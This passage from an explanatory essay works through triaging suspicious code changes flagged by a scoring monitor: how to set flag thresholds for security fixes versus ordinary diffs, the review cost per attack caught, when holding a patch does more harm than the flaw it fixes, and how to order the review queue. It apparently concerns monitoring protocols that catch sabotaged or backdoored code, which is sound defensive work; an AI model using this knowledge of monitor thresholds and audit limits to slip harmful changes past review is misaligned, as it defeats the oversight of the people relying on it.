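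L is the damage that review would prevent, which is less than the damage an attack could do. If experts recognise only 30% of attacks on a component, L is 30% of the possible damage. Experts may therefore prevent more damage by reviewing code they know well than by reviewing more dangerous code they don't understand.

The rule also helps with the choice between 92 hours and ten. In the invented example, a score of 2.33 makes an ordinary diff about 12 times as likely to be harmful as it seemed before scoring, but a security fix only 1.9 times as likely, because honest fixes often score that high. If an ordinary diff and a security fix both score 2.33, an expert should therefore read the ordinary diff first, provided the two started with the same probability of harm, would do equal damage and would take equally long to review.

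Security changes and other changes usually won't be equally important. Attackers have more reason to change security code, and a successful attack on it can do more damage. If these factors make security changes 6.2 times as important per hour of review, the company should use a threshold of 2.33 for both kinds. If security changes are less important than that, it should use a higher threshold for them.

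The company can also work out how much more review time the lower threshold takes for each extra attack it flags. Moving from 3.33 to 2.33 adds about 82 hours of review per 1,000 honest fixes and raises the share of attacks flagged from 37% to 75%. The decision depends heavily on the base rate of attacks, because each extra attack flagged takes about 220 hours of review if there is one attack for every 1,000 honest fixes, and about 2,200 hours if there is one for every 10,000.

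### When a held patch leaves a flaw open

The rule assumes that unread changes are merged. Many companies would instead hold a flagged change until someone reads it, and with a security fix, this leaves the flaw open. If c is the expected damage per day from the open flaw and w the number of days the patch waits, holding the patch is worthwhile only if:

pL > (1 − p)cw

The left side is the damage that review prevents if the patch is harmful, and the right side is the damage that waiting causes if it is legitimate. If p is 0.1% and L is $1,000,000, holding the patch prevents $1,000 of expected damage. If the flaw has a 0.1% chance per day of leading to a $500,000 break-in, each day of waiting adds about $500 of expected damage, so holding the patch for more than two days does more harm than good. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 5% a day, the limit is about an hour.

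A lower threshold makes these waits much longer because each flagged patch delays the ones behind it. Suppose that all 1,000 honest fixes arrive at once and one expert reviews the flagged ones at an hour each. With ten flags, the flagged patches spend a total of 55 working hours waiting or in review. With 92 flags, about nine times as many, the total is 4,278 hours, which is almost 80 times as long.

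A safety-usefulness curve that counts every merged change as useful work retained doesn't show the harm from delays. A patch that an expert clears after three weeks counts the same as one that goes through at once, even though attackers had three weeks to exploit the flaw. For security fixes, the usefulness measure should subtract the damage attackers do while patches wait.

Holding changes also affects the order in which experts should read them. If every flagged change will eventually get a review, the order doesn't affect how many attacks the experts catch, only how long the honest patches wait. If patches A and B are at the front of the queue, reading A first delays B by A's review time, and reading B first delays A by B's review time. A should therefore go first if it has the higher c / h, where c is the harm from delaying a patch and h is the hours needed to review it. An urgent patch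 that takes 15 minutes to check should go ahead of an equally urgent one that takes two hours, even if the longer one looks more suspicious.

While an expert reads the patch, companies can also reduce c, the harm from waiting, by switching off the vulnerable feature or blocking malicious packets before they reach the program. In the invented network program, a filter that dropped any packet with a stated name length above 256 would stop the original overflow and give the expert time to find out where `packet_len` comes from.
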